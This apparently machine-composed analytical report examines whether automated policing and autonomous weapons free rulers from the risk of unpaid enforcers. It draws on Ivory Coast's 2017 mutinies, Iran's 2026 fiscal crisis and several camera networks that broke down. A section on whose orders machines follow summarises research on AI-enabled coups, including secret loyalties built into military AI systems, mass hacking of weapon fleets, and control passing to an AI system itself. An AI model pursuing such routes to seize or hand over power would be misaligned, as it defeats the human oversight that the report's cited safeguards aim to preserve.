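# Whether automated enforcement removes the fiscal-crisis check on rulers

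## How does running out of money threaten a ruler through unpaid soldiers and police?

Every government relies partly on soldiers, police officers, prison guards and security agents to carry out its orders by force or the threat of it. These enforcers live on wages, which in most modern states come from the treasury. If a ruler runs out of money and can't pay them, they may stop obeying, and the ruler then has few other ways of making anyone comply. In this report, the fiscal-crisis check means this limit on rulers. Nobody designed it or wrote it into a constitution, but it gives even a dictator a reason to keep some money in reserve and to pay the army before the teachers.

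Machines now do some of the work of surveillance, policing and fighting. They aren't paid wages, so automated enforcement might remove the check that a fiscal crisis places on rulers. The answer depends first on how that check works when the enforcers are people, and on how reliable it has been.

### From an empty treasury to a mutiny

The trouble starts when taxes shrink in a slump or the state loses its rents, meaning income such as oil revenue that needs little cooperation from the population. Rents can vanish within weeks if prices collapse or a foreign navy closes the ports. They also tend to arrive as hard currency, foreign money that is accepted abroad and that the government cannot print.

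The ruler then decides whose funding to cut. A ruler who fears the security forces will usually cut subsidies, building projects and pensions before their wages. Arrears (wages that are due but unpaid) in the police and army are therefore a late sign of a fiscal crisis. They can also mean that one force has lost out to another in competing for the remaining money. Printing money to cover wages doesn't solve the problem, because the wages arrive on time but buy less.

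Unpaid soldiers and police can respond in several ways, some much riskier than others. The least risky is to work less. A policeman can take a second job or skip the night patrol, and a conscript can go home, without anyone else's agreement. Preying on civilians through bribes, roadblocks and theft is riskier. Most soldiers in Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) lived this way in the 1980s, and the president let them. This almost solves the ruler's problem, because the population ends up paying the army directly, but it erodes discipline and public patience.

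Open refusal of orders is more dangerous for soldiers because commanders can see it and punish it. A mutiny is refusal by a whole group, usually armed and with a list of demands, while a coup aims to replace the ruler. The difference matters for the fiscal-crisis check because mutineers who want back pay need somebody in office to pay them. Both require many people to act together. A soldier who refuses alone faces a court martial, but the authorities negotiate with a brigade that refuses together, so each soldier's choice depends on what he expects the others to do (threshold models of defection formalise this). "Defection" covers everything from refusing orders and standing aside to deserting or turning on the ruler.

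The ruler can respond by finding the money, conceding something else, or sending units that are still loyal against those that are not. If none of these works, the ruler falls.

### Whom the ruler has to keep happy

Some people's anger threatens a ruler more than others'. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors gave a formal account of this in a 2003 book, which *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (Zeilberger, 2024) restates and extends. The central concept is the winning coalition, the people whose support a ruler needs to stay in power and must therefore reward. They come from the selectorate, everyone who might have a say in who rules. The winning coalition is large in a democracy, but in a dictatorship it may be a few hundred officers, officials and businessmen.

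The ruler spends on public goods, such as roads or civil liberties, which benefit everyone, and on private goods, which go only to the coalition. Spending cannot exceed income:

*R + N r φ(g) ≥ p g + W z*

On the left, *R* is income that does not come from taxes, and the second term is tax revenue from a population of *N*. Tax revenue grows as public goods *g* make people more productive. On the right, *p* is the price of public goods, *W* is the number of people in the coalition, and *z* is what each member receives in private goods. A challenger makes a rival offer, and if even one member of the coalition prefers it, the ruler loses power.

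The ruler has an advantage over a challenger because a member who defects collects the challenger's offer immediately but has no guaranteed place in the new coalition. His chance of a place is the size of the coalition divided by the size of the selectorate, which is 300 out of 10,000, or 3%, in Zeilberger's numerical example. A member with a secure seat will therefore accept much less from the ruler than the challenger promises, and the ruler keeps the difference, about 20,780 units of revenue in the example. When Zeilberger drops the assumption of secure seats, so that members are just as unsure of their future under the ruler as under the challenger, the ruler has to match the rival offer in full and keeps no surplus.

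In this model, a fall in revenue alone does not unseat a ruler, because a challenger would face the same budget. The challenger's best offer shrinks along with the ruler's, so the ruler can still match it. A crisis becomes dangerous when it hurts the ruler more than it would hurt a successor, for instance because foreign lenders, or the state blockading the ports, would deal with someone else. It also becomes dangerous when the cuts look arbitrary and insiders begin to wonder who will be dropped next, which is Zeilberger's second case.

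The assumption that one defector is enough is too strong for most real governments. The model also covers little about ordinary soldiers, who, unlike some generals, would not belong to a coalition of 300. They matter when enough of them act together that the ruler cannot manage without them, and by then they have in effect forced their way into the coalition.

### Leverage over pay and leverage over orders

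Soldiers and police have two kinds of leverage over a ruler. They can refuse to work until they are paid, and a ruler with funds can end that dispute by paying them, without changing how he rules. They can also refuse an order they find abhorrent, typically an order to shoot at unarmed people or at their own comrades. Money may not settle this second kind of refusal, which can bring down a ruler even when his treasury is full. Arrears probably make it more likely, since an unpaid soldier loses less by disobeying. But a strike over wages is weak evidence about whether the same men would fire on a crowd once paid.

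The 2017 mutiny in Ivory Coast is a nearly pure example of soldiers using force to press a government for pay. In the early hours of 6 January, demobilised soldiers in Bouaké seized weapons from the local base and police stations, and demanded bonuses and higher pay. Serving troops soon joined them. Most of the mutineers had belonged to the Forces Nouvelles, a rebel movement that once controlled the north and whose fighters the government had taken into the army in 2011. By the next day the revolt had reached nine cities, and mutineers were blockading the defence ministry in Abidjan.

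The defence minister travelled to Bouaké and agreed to raise wages and pay bonuses. Some soldiers wanted the cash immediately instead of the following week, so they opened fire on the house where the talks had taken place and held the minister there for several hours. They then went back to barracks with the promise of money and, reportedly, an amnesty. President Alassane Ouattara dismissed the heads of the army, the police and the gendarmerie but stayed in office himself.

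The settlement did not end the unrest, because paying one group showed others what they could gain from a mutiny. Within two weeks gendarmes in Bouaké were asking to be included, and soldiers in Yamoussoukro who had never been rebels wanted similar bonuses. Members of the special forces rebelled in February on the same grounds. In May, after demobilised soldiers had demanded the money and civilian jobs promised to them in January, the original mutineers rose again and the government made another deal.

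Both kinds of leverage were present that May. Soldiers of the loyal Republican Guard were reluctant to fight their former colleagues, which made it harder for Ouattara to respond with force. The mutineers were not allies of the public, and in Bouaké and Korhogo gunfire hit at least eight civilians protesting against the mutiny.

Ivory Coast could afford to pay, however, because its economy had been growing fast since the end of the civil war. The fiscal-crisis check concerns rulers who cannot pay. An unpaid army is a serious risk to them, but they have often survived it. Paratroopers whom Zaire had not paid for months rioted and looted in Kinshasa in September 1991, yet President Mobutu Sese Seko held on until a war drove him out in 1997. Russia ran up large wage arrears to its armed forces in the 1990s, but they did not overthrow the government.

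### Iran in 2026

Iran is the current case, and its enforcers initially obeyed orders. By the end of 2025 the rial had lost 84% of its value against the dollar and food prices had risen 72%. Protests then spread to every province. On the evening of 8 January 2026 security forces opened fire in many cities at roughly the same moment, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation that the Hindustan Times carried as *The 48 Hours When Iran’s Future Hung in the Balance*. The government says around 3,000 people died, while human rights organisations have documented at least 7,000 deaths. Former members of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the force that defends the regime at home and abroad, told the reporters about a four-stage protocol for uprisings. The last stage permits military-grade weapons and puts the Guard in charge. Whatever effect the economic crisis had on the security forces,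 enough of them were still willing to shoot. A ruler can preside over a ruined economy for years and still pay the police.

Reports of unpaid enforcers appeared in March, shortly after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February. Iran International's *Pay delays hit Iran security units as morale declines* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that a notice had told members of the Special Units Command, the riot-control arm of the police, that some salaries would be late, the third such delay that year. Some army personnel had reportedly gone without pay for a second month. The sources said some personnel then refused to attend pro-government gatherings, which disrupted deployments in several major cities.

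Iran International is an opposition outlet, and no independent confirmation of these refusals has appeared. Even if the report is accurate, it describes men refusing to attend a rally over pay, which carries much lower stakes than refusing to fire. The outlet also reported that some senior commanders accused the Guard of exploiting a crisis at Bank Sepah, a state bank, to weaken the police, which fits the idea of forces competing for a shrinking budget.

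All of this happened before the American naval blockade, so the blockade cannot have caused it. According to World Israel News' *Iran exports $1 billion in petroleum products despite US naval blockade* (2026), the United States imposed the blockade in April, lifted it in June during negotiations and restored it on 14 July. Iran had earned $48 billion from crude oil and condensate (a very light oil) in 2025. In September 2026 its crude exports fell to zero, the first such month since the shipping-data firm Kpler began tracking them in 2013. Ma (2026) notes in *Iran is running out of money and can't even pay its troops* that oil normally supplies about a third of the state budget and is also a key source of funds for the Guard.

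The same article reports that on 16 October Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, said that the Guard "is not paying its troops" and that allied militias abroad were holding back their own fighters' wages to send it money. Cooper commands the forces that enforce the blockade, so he has a strong reason to say that it is working. Iran rejected the claim, according to UA.News' *Iran rejects US claims of IRGC cash shortage*, which relays an Al Jazeera report, and its central bank governor called talk of economic collapse an illusion.

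Evidence from outside the two governments is thin. *Iran delays salaries for IRGC under weight of US pressure* (Ali, 2026) reported that members of the Guard and its paramilitary force, the Basij, were waiting for overdue salaries, in some cases for months. The only first-hand source the article describes is one Guard member's family, and the outlets that published the article are firmly hostile to Tehran.

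The reporting on the militias is somewhat better. *Iran's Financial Woes Hit Iraqi Militia Paychecks* (Hussein, 2026), published by the US-funded broadcaster Alhurra, cites five people, three of them fighters, who said that most members of three Iran-aligned groups in Iraq had gone at least two months without pay. The minority enrolled in the Iraqi state's own militia programme still received their pay. If this is right, the shortage reached Iran's allied militias abroad first, as one would expect of a government protecting its core forces, but it does not show that those core forces are unpaid.

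Inflation is less open to dispute, because Iran itself reported that prices in October were 88.7% higher than a year earlier. A wage that had stayed the same in rials would buy about 53% of what it bought the previous October. At that rate of inflation, a salary that arrives three months late has also lost roughly 15% of its value. So Iran's enforcers may have taken a deep pay cut even if they were always paid on time, depending on whether they got raises, which nobody outside the government seems to have documented.

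The evidence of unpaid civilian wages and pensions is also stronger. Ma (2026) reported in *'We have no money.'* on 28 November, the 137th day of the renewed blockade, that President Masoud Pezeshkian had said "We have no money" on national television and that state workers and pensioners had gone unpaid. Retirees and labour unions have protested, some with slogans against the regime. Yet the experts Ma summarises do not think the unrest is strong enough to threaten the government's hold on power, and officials have tolerated protests about living conditions. On 30 November, the Associated Press reported in *War-weary Iranians face cuts in electricity, heating gas and even bread* (The Times of Israel, 2026) that scattered protests over low wages had so far stayed apolitical.

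As far as anyone can tell, Iran's security forces still report for duty. *Iran's Regime Deploys 60,000 Security Forces in Tehran* (Miller, 2026) reports that 60,000 were on full alert in the capital on 21 November. The number is unconfirmed and comes from another opposition outlet, but a source that wants the regime to fall has little reason to exaggerate how many men still obey it, except perhaps to show that the regime is afraid.

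Perhaps the chain has not run further because the American claims are overstated and the Guard is still getting paid. Another possible reason is that the armed forces have money of their own. A Reuters investigation, published in Cyprus Mail as *Iran’s military agencies are slipping hardware past the US blockade* (2026), traced a network of more than 5,000 military agencies, some tied to the Guard, that had imported at least $2 billion of hardware, explosives and trucks since January 2025. Middlemen working for the network pay for goods with the proceeds of illicit oil sales. That money bought weapons components, and Reuters did not show that it covers wages. But an army with its own income can keep operating after the treasury runs out of money, at least while some oil still gets out.

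The winning-coalition model suggests a third explanation. A Guard officer who helped put down the January protests has very poor prospects under any government the protesters would accept. His chance of a place in the next coalition may be well below Zeilberger's 3%, so he can put up with a lot of late pay before defecting looks attractive. This is a guess about motives, and it would apply much less to an army conscript or a traffic policeman.

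Iran had also not yet felt the full loss of revenue by early December. Sharifi's *With Oil Revenue Running Out, Iran Teases Breaking US Blockade* reports that buyers were still paying for oil shipped before the blockade resumed, and that Kpler projected income from crude and condensate would reach zero only in mid-December. Sales of refined products and petrochemicals continued, but World Israel News puts them at about $1 billion over the whole blockade, a small fraction of what crude used to bring in.

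## Why would machine enforcers free a ruler from this threat?

Every month, Iran's government has to pay the men it posts on the streets of Tehran, and each late payday carries some risk. Drones and cameras draw no wages, so a ruler who relied on machines might escape that risk. Since at least 2012, writers have argued that autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding each time whether to fire, could make rulers safer from their own forces. Most of these writers were thinking of soldiers who refuse to shoot, and few discussed soldiers who go unpaid, so their arguments apply to the fiscal-crisis check less directly than they first appear to.

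### How the argument developed

In November 2012 Tom Malinowski, then Washington director of the campaign group Human Rights Watch, called for a treaty against weapons that can kill without human intervention. He listed leaders who failed to take or keep power because their troops would not fire on the people: the communist plotters of 1991 in the Soviet Union, Slobodan Milosevic in Serbia, Hosni Mubarak in Egypt and Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali in Tunisia. He argued that most soldiers have limits, which come from morality, empathy, revulsion, loyalty to their community or fear of punishment. If Bashar al-Assad of Syria had drones programmed to kill protest leaders, or to fire on any group of more than five people, Malinowski argued, he would have "an army that will never refuse an order".

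Malinowski did not mention wages. Assad's case also shows that refusal is an unreliable check, since his forces fought on for twelve more years before the army collapsed in December 2024.

The researcher Heather Roff brought money into the argument in 2016, in a post about autonomous weapons on Duck of Minerva, a blog about world politics. She argued that a ruler who could oppress members of the winning coalition cheaply and reliably might not need to reward them. Weapons linked to systems that track people's movements, faces and online activity could do the oppressing. The ruler would not have to reward the weapons, and could change policy without losing their service. Instead of paying coalition members, the ruler could frighten them into supporting him.

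Roff also considered an objection to her own argument, which is that rulers need large bureaucracies, and the people in them want something in return for their support. She accepted that this has been true in most cases so far, perhaps all. But every past system of terror relied on human beings, who are corruptible, jealous and fickle, so in her view we can't infer from history what would happen once a ruler could do without them. Her answer seems right about the people who pull the triggers, but it is weaker for the technicians, clerks and commanders who would remain.

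By 2025 the argument had spread from weapons to the whole state. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways in which human security forces restrain a government. If a government antagonises its forces, or badly harms the part of the population they come from, they may overthrow it or stand by while someone else does. Whole organisations and individual officers can also refuse particular orders. The paper expects automation to weaken both restraints while making the forces more powerful. Failing to pay an army is an obvious way to antagonise it, so the fiscal-crisis check is consistent with this account. The paper comes closest to discussing that check when it notes that oil states use their wealth to keep the military loyal.

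Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers AI much more advanced than what existed at the time, including robots that could fully replace soldiers. Even dictators rely on other people today, which spreads some power through society. AI systems could instead be "singularly loyal", built to follow one person or a small group. A ruler with enough of them could eventually replace everyone he relies on, including the allies who helped him into office.

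*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) makes a similar argument about a dictator already in power, and cites the book by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors for the claim that he currently needs a coalition. It adds that machine loyalty could be unusually durable. Human supporters change their minds, retire and die, but a regime could store a copy of an AI model it trusted and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies.

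*Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) makes a different argument, which starts from mass armies. Elites who needed millions of citizens to fight had a reason to offer them political rights, and parliaments passed most of Europe's universal suffrage laws around major wars. If drones make citizen soldiers unnecessary, elites lose that reason, while cheaper surveillance makes revolts easier to prevent. This could explain a decline of democracy over decades, but it is little help in predicting whether a particular ruler would survive six months without revenue.

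### Wages, orders and coordination

These arguments mix three claims: machines draw no wage, they don't judge their orders, and they don't coordinate with one another against the ruler. Any of these could be true without the others, so it helps to consider them separately.

The claim about wages is the one that Roff makes central. In Zeilberger's model, the coalition's private rewards cost the ruler *W z*, or members times reward. Suppose that machines make *m* members dispensable, for instance generals whom the ruler rewarded only because troops followed them. If he buys *k* machines at a cost of *c* each, this part of his budget becomes

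*(W − m) z + k c*

Machine enforcers could cost a ruler more or less in total than human ones, but their price would certainly be determined differently. A general's reward depends on what a rival would offer him. A rival can't make an offer to a machine, so its cost depends on engineering, fuel and the price of parts. The claim about wages therefore combines the idea that machines are cheaper than men, which may be false, with the idea that they don't bargain, which is much more likely to be true.

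The model also implies that automation could make the remaining coalition members more loyal. If automation cut the coalition in Zeilberger's example from 300 to 100 (an invented figure) and the selectorate stayed the same size, a defector's chance of a place in the next coalition would fall from 3% to 1%, so each member would stay loyal for a smaller reward. This effect disappears if the selectorate shrinks in proportion, which might happen because many of its members get their say in who rules by commanding armed men.

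Malinowski claims that machines don't judge orders, and Davidson and his co-authors at Forethought also rely heavily on this claim. They say human reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history. But they don't think AI systems would be loyal to leaders by default. They expect pressure to make these systems follow the law and ethical norms, and they want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups. Whether a machine refuses orders is therefore partly a design choice. A ruler who builds his own machines can probably get the obedience he wants, but one who buys them from abroad may have to accept someone else's design.

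A mutiny depends heavily on what each soldier expects the others to do. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explains this using Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers mostly want to avoid fighting one another and to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore capture a radio station and announce that they have already won. If nobody contradicts them, the rest of the army believes them and goes along. A simple drone doesn't form expectations about other drones, so a rumour can't turn a fleet of them against the ruler.

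This is less certain for AI systems that can plan and act for themselves. Kulveit and colleagues write that AI officials, unlike human ones, don't form independent power bases, but only "if successfully controlled". *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) denies that authoritarian states could control them for long. It predicts that AI will make such states less secure, because autonomous agents could act against the regime and the regime could not punish them. The point about punishment is a good one, since fear of a court martial does much to keep unpaid soldiers in line. A ruler could still switch off or retrain a disobedient system, but only if he noticed the disobedience in time. The objection hardly applies to simpler machines, such as a camera network or a drone on a preset route, because they have no aims of their own.

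### If the machines still cost money

Machine enforcers would still cost money. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to own and operate, which might fall below $1 with mass production. At $18, one robot on duty around the clock would cost about $158,000 a year. Any machine force needs energy, repairs and parts, and some of those bills fall due every month, as wages do.

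The expense of robots doesn't weaken the claim about obedience, because an expensive robot is no more likely to object to an order than a cheap one. But obedience mainly protects a ruler from enforcers who refuse orders on grounds of conscience, which is a different danger from falling behind on payments. Even if Malinowski is right about everything, a ruler could still run out of money to keep his drones flying.

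Automated enforcement would remove the most dangerous responses to arrears, mutiny and coup, because machines would not join forces against a ruler who failed to pay for their upkeep. Unpaid bills might still ground a fleet of drones, and a grounded drone does no more to stop a demonstration than a policeman who stays at home, although the policeman might later join the demonstration. The ruler could therefore still be left with fewer enforcers, which can be enough to bring him down if somebody else is ready to overthrow him.

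The claim about wages is weakened the most. The ruler would still owe money, but to mechanics and suppliers, who are less dangerous creditors than men with guns. Roff assumed that autonomous weapons would be a cheap way to hold power, but she gave no figures. She also addressed the objection that people eventually rise up against constant surveillance and terror. She replied that a ruler might survive anyway, depending on the type of regime, its access to free resources, its foreign aid and its technological capacities. Two of these conditions, free resources and foreign aid, are sources of income, so the ruler's survival could still depend on money. Von Knebel likewise thinks citizens might keep some protection because governments need taxes to pay for wars.

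A reader's comment under Roff's post describes a version that needs much less technology, in which riot-control robots still require many people to supervise them remotely. The ruler could use fewer operators than he now has riot police, monitor them through digital records and gather them in a few buildings, where a small number of armed loyalists could manage many unarmed staff. In a crisis he could pay the loyalists first, since the wages of several hundred guards are much easier to find than those of the 60,000 men reportedly on alert in Tehran. The operators could strike but would have no weapons, although a strike in a few buildings might stop every robot at once.

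### Would the machines be enough?

All of this assumes that the machines can do the job. *A Hazard to Human Rights* (Human Rights Watch, 2025) doubts that autonomous weapons could police a protest. They would have to judge whether a crowd was turning violent, tell an attacker from someone acting in self-defence, and recognise that a gas mask or a mock weapon may be part of the protesters' message. Police officers can also calm people by talking to them, which Human Rights Watch thinks autonomous weapons could not do. The organisation repeated its concern about protests in *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (March 2026).

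Most of these doubts concern lawful policing, which permits force only when necessary and proportionate. A ruler willing to fire into a crowd doesn't need a machine that can meet those standards, but a robot that kills bystanders or can't negotiate might still turn a small protest into a large one. But the commenter on Duck of Minerva suggests that robots could make protests easier to suppress without creating powerful symbols. Robots don't have to protect themselves as officers do, so they could use more nonlethal force. It isn't clear which effect would be larger.

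The machines may not have to work especially well if people fear them. Human Rights Watch quotes the philosopher Peter Asaro, who argues that the mere threat of automated violence could keep tyrants in power, much as fear of the police often keeps people at home today. That fear might last for a while after the government can no longer pay for maintenance, because people can't easily tell how many of its drones still fly.

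Dispersing a protest is also much easier than running a country. Davidson told AXRP about a coup in Ghana whose leaders faced such widespread dissatisfaction that they handed power back to a more democratic government. The soldiers had the guns, but they needed the rest of society to cooperate. Davidson argues that sufficiently powerful AI could replace the uncooperative workers too. That would require automating most of an economy, which is much harder than automating a police force. Until then, a general strike would be especially damaging to a ruler already short of money, because it would cut the revenue that pays for the machines.

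The ruler's opponents might also have machines. Von Knebel cites a prediction that fully autonomous weapons will become widely available to non-state groups within two decades, which would give elites a reason to keep appeasing the public.

### Whose orders the machines follow

A machine that never refuses an order still needs someone to give it orders. In the AXRP interview, Davidson says that the loyalties of an automated army would be "up for grabs", and current law might permit robots that just follow the head of state. A sitting dictator would presumably want such robots. But if the whole force follows one person's commands, anyone who can issue commands in his name can take control of it.

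A plotter who relies on human soldiers has to persuade many people, or at least convince them that he has already won. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how AI companies use their systems internally, argues that a small group could use advanced AI to carry out a coup without recruiting many conspirators. Control could pass to people with privileged access to the AI, people who gained access illicitly, or the AI system itself.

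Forethought describes several ways this could happen. Developers could build secret loyalties into military systems, which would pass every test and later obey someone who secretly controls them. An intruder could hack many weapons at once, particularly if one developer's AI had designed most of them and they shared flaws. Or somebody with exclusive access to advanced AI could quietly build a separate force. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that hacking is more attractive than other attacks because the attacker can use the weapons as well as deprive the ruler of them.

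A rival might need to capture only a small part of the force. According to Forethought, coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could prevent other units from intervening. Davidson suggests in the interview that 10% of an automated force could be enough if the other 90% did nothing by default in a constitutional crisis. A careful designer might well program drones to hold their fire when they receive conflicting orders, which would help the plotter.

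Von Knebel expects autocrats' military advantage to make coups less likely, while MacAskill and Moorhouse think automated militaries could make them more likely. They may disagree because they are considering different plotters. Both could be right, since automation makes a revolt by ordinary soldiers harder but a seizure of power by engineers, senior officials or foreign intruders easier. Nobody can yet say which change would matter more. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but they all depended on human forces, so they offer little guidance on how often an automated one would work.

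Forethought proposes distributing control of military AI so that no single person can direct enough of it to stage a coup. Orders could require approval from several senior officials, and governments could buy systems from several independent providers. Forethought designed these measures for democracies. A dictator who adopted them would again depend on people who can refuse him, and he would have to keep them happy, but if he kept sole command, a rival would have only one set of controls to capture.

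Unlike an army, that group could be small enough for the ruler to pay well even in a severe crisis. But each member would have far more leverage than an unpaid private. A rival with foreign money might need to win over only the administrator who controls access to the command system, rather than whole brigades. That administrator would probably be easier to bribe if his salary were three months late.

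## How much enforcement is automated today, and what happens to it when funds run short?

Police and armies in 2026 are only partly automated. People still operate and maintain the machines, and the degree of automation varies a lot from task to task. No ruler yet has a force that one administrator could hand over to a rival, and nobody has run a fully automated force through a fiscal crisis. The closest thing to a test comes from a few cities that bought large camera networks and then failed to pay for their upkeep.

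### What machines do and what people still do

Surveillance is the most automated enforcement task. IBTimes UK's *LAPD Drone Flight Data Reveals Secret Spying On Anti-Trump And Anti-ICE Protests* (2026) describes flight records showing that Los Angeles police launched drones 32 times over a single rally against President Trump in March 2026. Skydio, which supplies the drones, has shown two operators controlling eight of them at once in a sales demonstration. Police may not match that in practice, but even half as many drones per operator would save a lot of labour.

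Machines are also good at identifying people whose faces are already on file. Dubai's police have a driverless patrol car that checks faces and number plates against lists of wanted people. When it finds a match, it alerts an operations room, and officers act on the alert (Gulf News, *Dubai Police robot patrol can identify wanted people and vehicles*, 2026). During recent youth protests in New Delhi, police ran footage from drones, body cameras and street cameras through facial recognition to pick out organisers, and often detained them before a demonstration could form. Facial recognition helped commanders decide whom to arrest, but the operation still took thousands of paramilitary police, with army units on standby, according to Defence24's *Drones, AI and troops in New Delhi*.

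The robots that patrol streets mostly direct traffic and issue warnings. Police in Hangzhou, China, estimate that traffic robots have cut officers' workload at main junctions by 30 to 50% during rush hour, according to LaPresse's *Cina, i robot vigili urbani diventano sempre più "intelligenti"* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Robots Join China's Police Force As Autonomous Machines Take On Street Patrols* (2026) reports that Bantian, a district of Shenzhen, has opened a police station with humanoid robots, robot dogs and drones, but authorities say the machines will assist officers rather than replace them. The United States may be losing interest in such robots. Iowa Public Radio's *The rise and fall of AI-assisted robot guards and cops* (2026) cites a count of at least 21 security-robot systems across the country in a decade, which isn't many.

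Police have started to drop tear gas from drones. In August 2026, police in Chandigarh, in northern India, did so when protesters carrying swords reached the barricades. An operator controlled the drone from a safe spot nearby. Hindustan Times' *Faced with swords, Chandigarh police use drones to drop tear gas shells* reports that police used 100 shells that day and threw most of them by hand. On 28 November, police in Tirana apparently used the same method on Albanians demanding the prime minister's resignation, and protesters brought down and destroyed at least one drone, according to Kosmo's *Polizei setzt Tränengas-Drohnen ein* (2026). The evidence is social media video, and UNN's *In Albania, security forces used drones to drop tear gas grenades* (2026) notes that officials hadn't confirmed it. The Tirana police also used water cannon and rubber bullets, so the drones supplemented the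 riot squad.

None of these machines can put anyone in a cell. Ivan Sun, a University of Delaware professor who studies police robots, expects them to use force and chase suspects before long, but he doesn't expect them to replace officers completely, according to The News International's *AI-powered police robots to fight crime by 2028*. The nearest thing to automated detention so far was probably China's pandemic health code, an app whose colour determined whether a person could travel or even leave home. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) discusses a 2022 case in which officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest.

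American police first killed someone with a robot in 2016, when officers in Dallas used one to detonate explosives during a standoff with a sniper (Har and Lauer 2022, *San Francisco police approved to deploy 'killer robots'*). Killing with robots is common in war, and the best evidence of how many people are needed to do it comes from Ukraine.

### The assault near Lyptsi

In December 2024 the Khartiia Brigade of Ukraine's National Guard attacked a fortified Russian position near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, without sending in infantry first. Over an hour or two, it used ground vehicles carrying machine guns or explosives, small attack drones, and larger copters that dropped munitions. Severini (2026) opens *War by Other Means* with this assault, stressing that no Ukrainians were on the battlefield, and argues that robotic warfare is moving power from citizens towards the firms that make the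 machines.

The all-drone assault still took just under 100 soldiers for about 30 drones, officers told the Kyiv Independent (*Inside Ukraine's historic first all-drone assault on Russian positions*, 2025). That is roughly three people per drone, counting planners, logisticians and support staff. Each drone had its own pilot because the brigade didn't use swarm technology, which would let drones coordinate among themselves. The soldiers rehearsed three times. After the ground drones had finished, infantry moved in and held the position.

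In *Ukraine’s Uncrewed Air and Ground Systems Teaming Marks a Watershed Moment*, the US Army analyst Boyer (2025) counts more than 50 machines, which would lower the ratio to about two people per machine. He also says planning began in July, whereas the officers describe an order to organise the assault within a week. Most of what is known about the operation seems to come from the brigade, which had good reason to publicise it.

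On either count the brigade saved lives but not wages, because its pilots still had to be paid. They could also have refused to fly. Drone units elsewhere in Ukraine have been growing. One unmanned-systems battalion in the Azov brigade went from about 170 people to more than 450 in a year, its commander told the Ukrainian outlet NV. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that in July 2025 another brigade took Russian soldiers prisoner using only drones and a ground robot, which broadcast a message to them. This comes close to an arrest by machine, but drone pilots were again in control.

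Sources disagree about whether any weapons now work without people. Severini writes that both sides in Ukraine have fielded fully autonomous drones and that these have killed soldiers. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, published by the Carnegie Endowment two months later, says all unmanned systems still require at least one human pilot and often a crew. They may partly be describing the same drones, since a drone with terminal guidance that loses its radio link can continue by itself towards a target the pilot has already chosen. One Ukrainian company sells such guidance modules for $300 per drone, and AI-assisted navigation reportedly raises the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. A ruler who still relied on operators could therefore get much more out of each one.

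Steckler groups the barriers to military adoption under eight headings: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration and oversight. He is writing about the Pentagon, and a dictator could probably ignore some of the political and oversight barriers, but would still face the technical ones. The best object-detection models that fit on small devices perform about 30% worse than the laboratory versions, and small, cheap drones can't carry the extra sensors that reliable navigation needs. Steckler thinks a total war would lower most of the barriers, because the government would spend whatever it took. A regime facing a revolt might feel the same urgency, but it couldn't spend that freely if it were also running out of money.

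### The problem of false alarms

A ruler with too few police would especially like machines to find opponents before they act. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that this involves a tradeoff that better software can't remove. Any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold for raising an alarm, and lowering it catches more real opponents but also flags more innocent people.

Most flags are false because real threats are so rare. In one of their examples, a system scans a million people, including ten real threats. Suppose it classifies 99% of each group correctly. It will catch nearly all of the ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one flag in a thousand will be right. With invented figures for a stricter threshold, if the system flagged 0.1% of the innocent people and caught half of the threats, the police would still have about 1,000 false leads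 and would miss five of the ten threats.

Somebody has to check these flags. Suppose each check takes an officer two hours (also an invented figure). For a country of 90 million people, one scan would produce about 900,000 flags, which is a year's work for roughly 1,000 officers. A large police state could afford that. If the system produced a fresh set of flags every week, checking them would take more than 50,000 officers, and the ruler would be back to paying a large force. So how much labour prediction saves depends heavily on how often the ruler wants new predictions.

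The ruler could skip the checking and arrest everyone on the list. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect this to provoke a backlash, and people who see that obedience doesn't protect them have less reason to obey. Human reviewers may not help much either. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six policing, surveillance and military systems, from American number-plate readers to China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform, and found that weak compliance by users could make human oversight meaningless. Reviewers who approve everything still expect a salary, even though they don't restrain the ruler.

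This argument is much weaker once people are already protesting. The police are looking for nearly everyone a camera records at a banned march, so the rare-events problem mostly disappears. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works well for confirming the identities of known individuals, which is roughly how the Delhi police used it.

Identifying people does not by itself get them off the street. After the protests that began in 2022, Iran installed AI cameras to catch women breaking the dress code, but many women kept defying it. The cameras didn't keep people at home in January 2026 either. Anastasopoulos and Lian attribute the regime's survival to live ammunition and foreign Shia militias, which means it still depended on human enforcers.

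### Three camera networks that broke down

Nigeria's National Public Security Communication System cost $470 million. The government signed the contract with the Chinese company ZTE in 2010, and the state-owned China Eximbank lent the government 85% of the price, according to AidData's *China Eximbank provides $399.5 preferential buyer’s credit*. The system included about 2,000 cameras in Abuja and Lagos, but most of it was communications equipment for the police. Parts of it ran from January to June 2013. The cameras had solar panels, but the base stations needed diesel, and money for it ran short. By early 2014 nearly the whole network was off, as the Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay reports. ZTE's maintenance contracts later lapsed.

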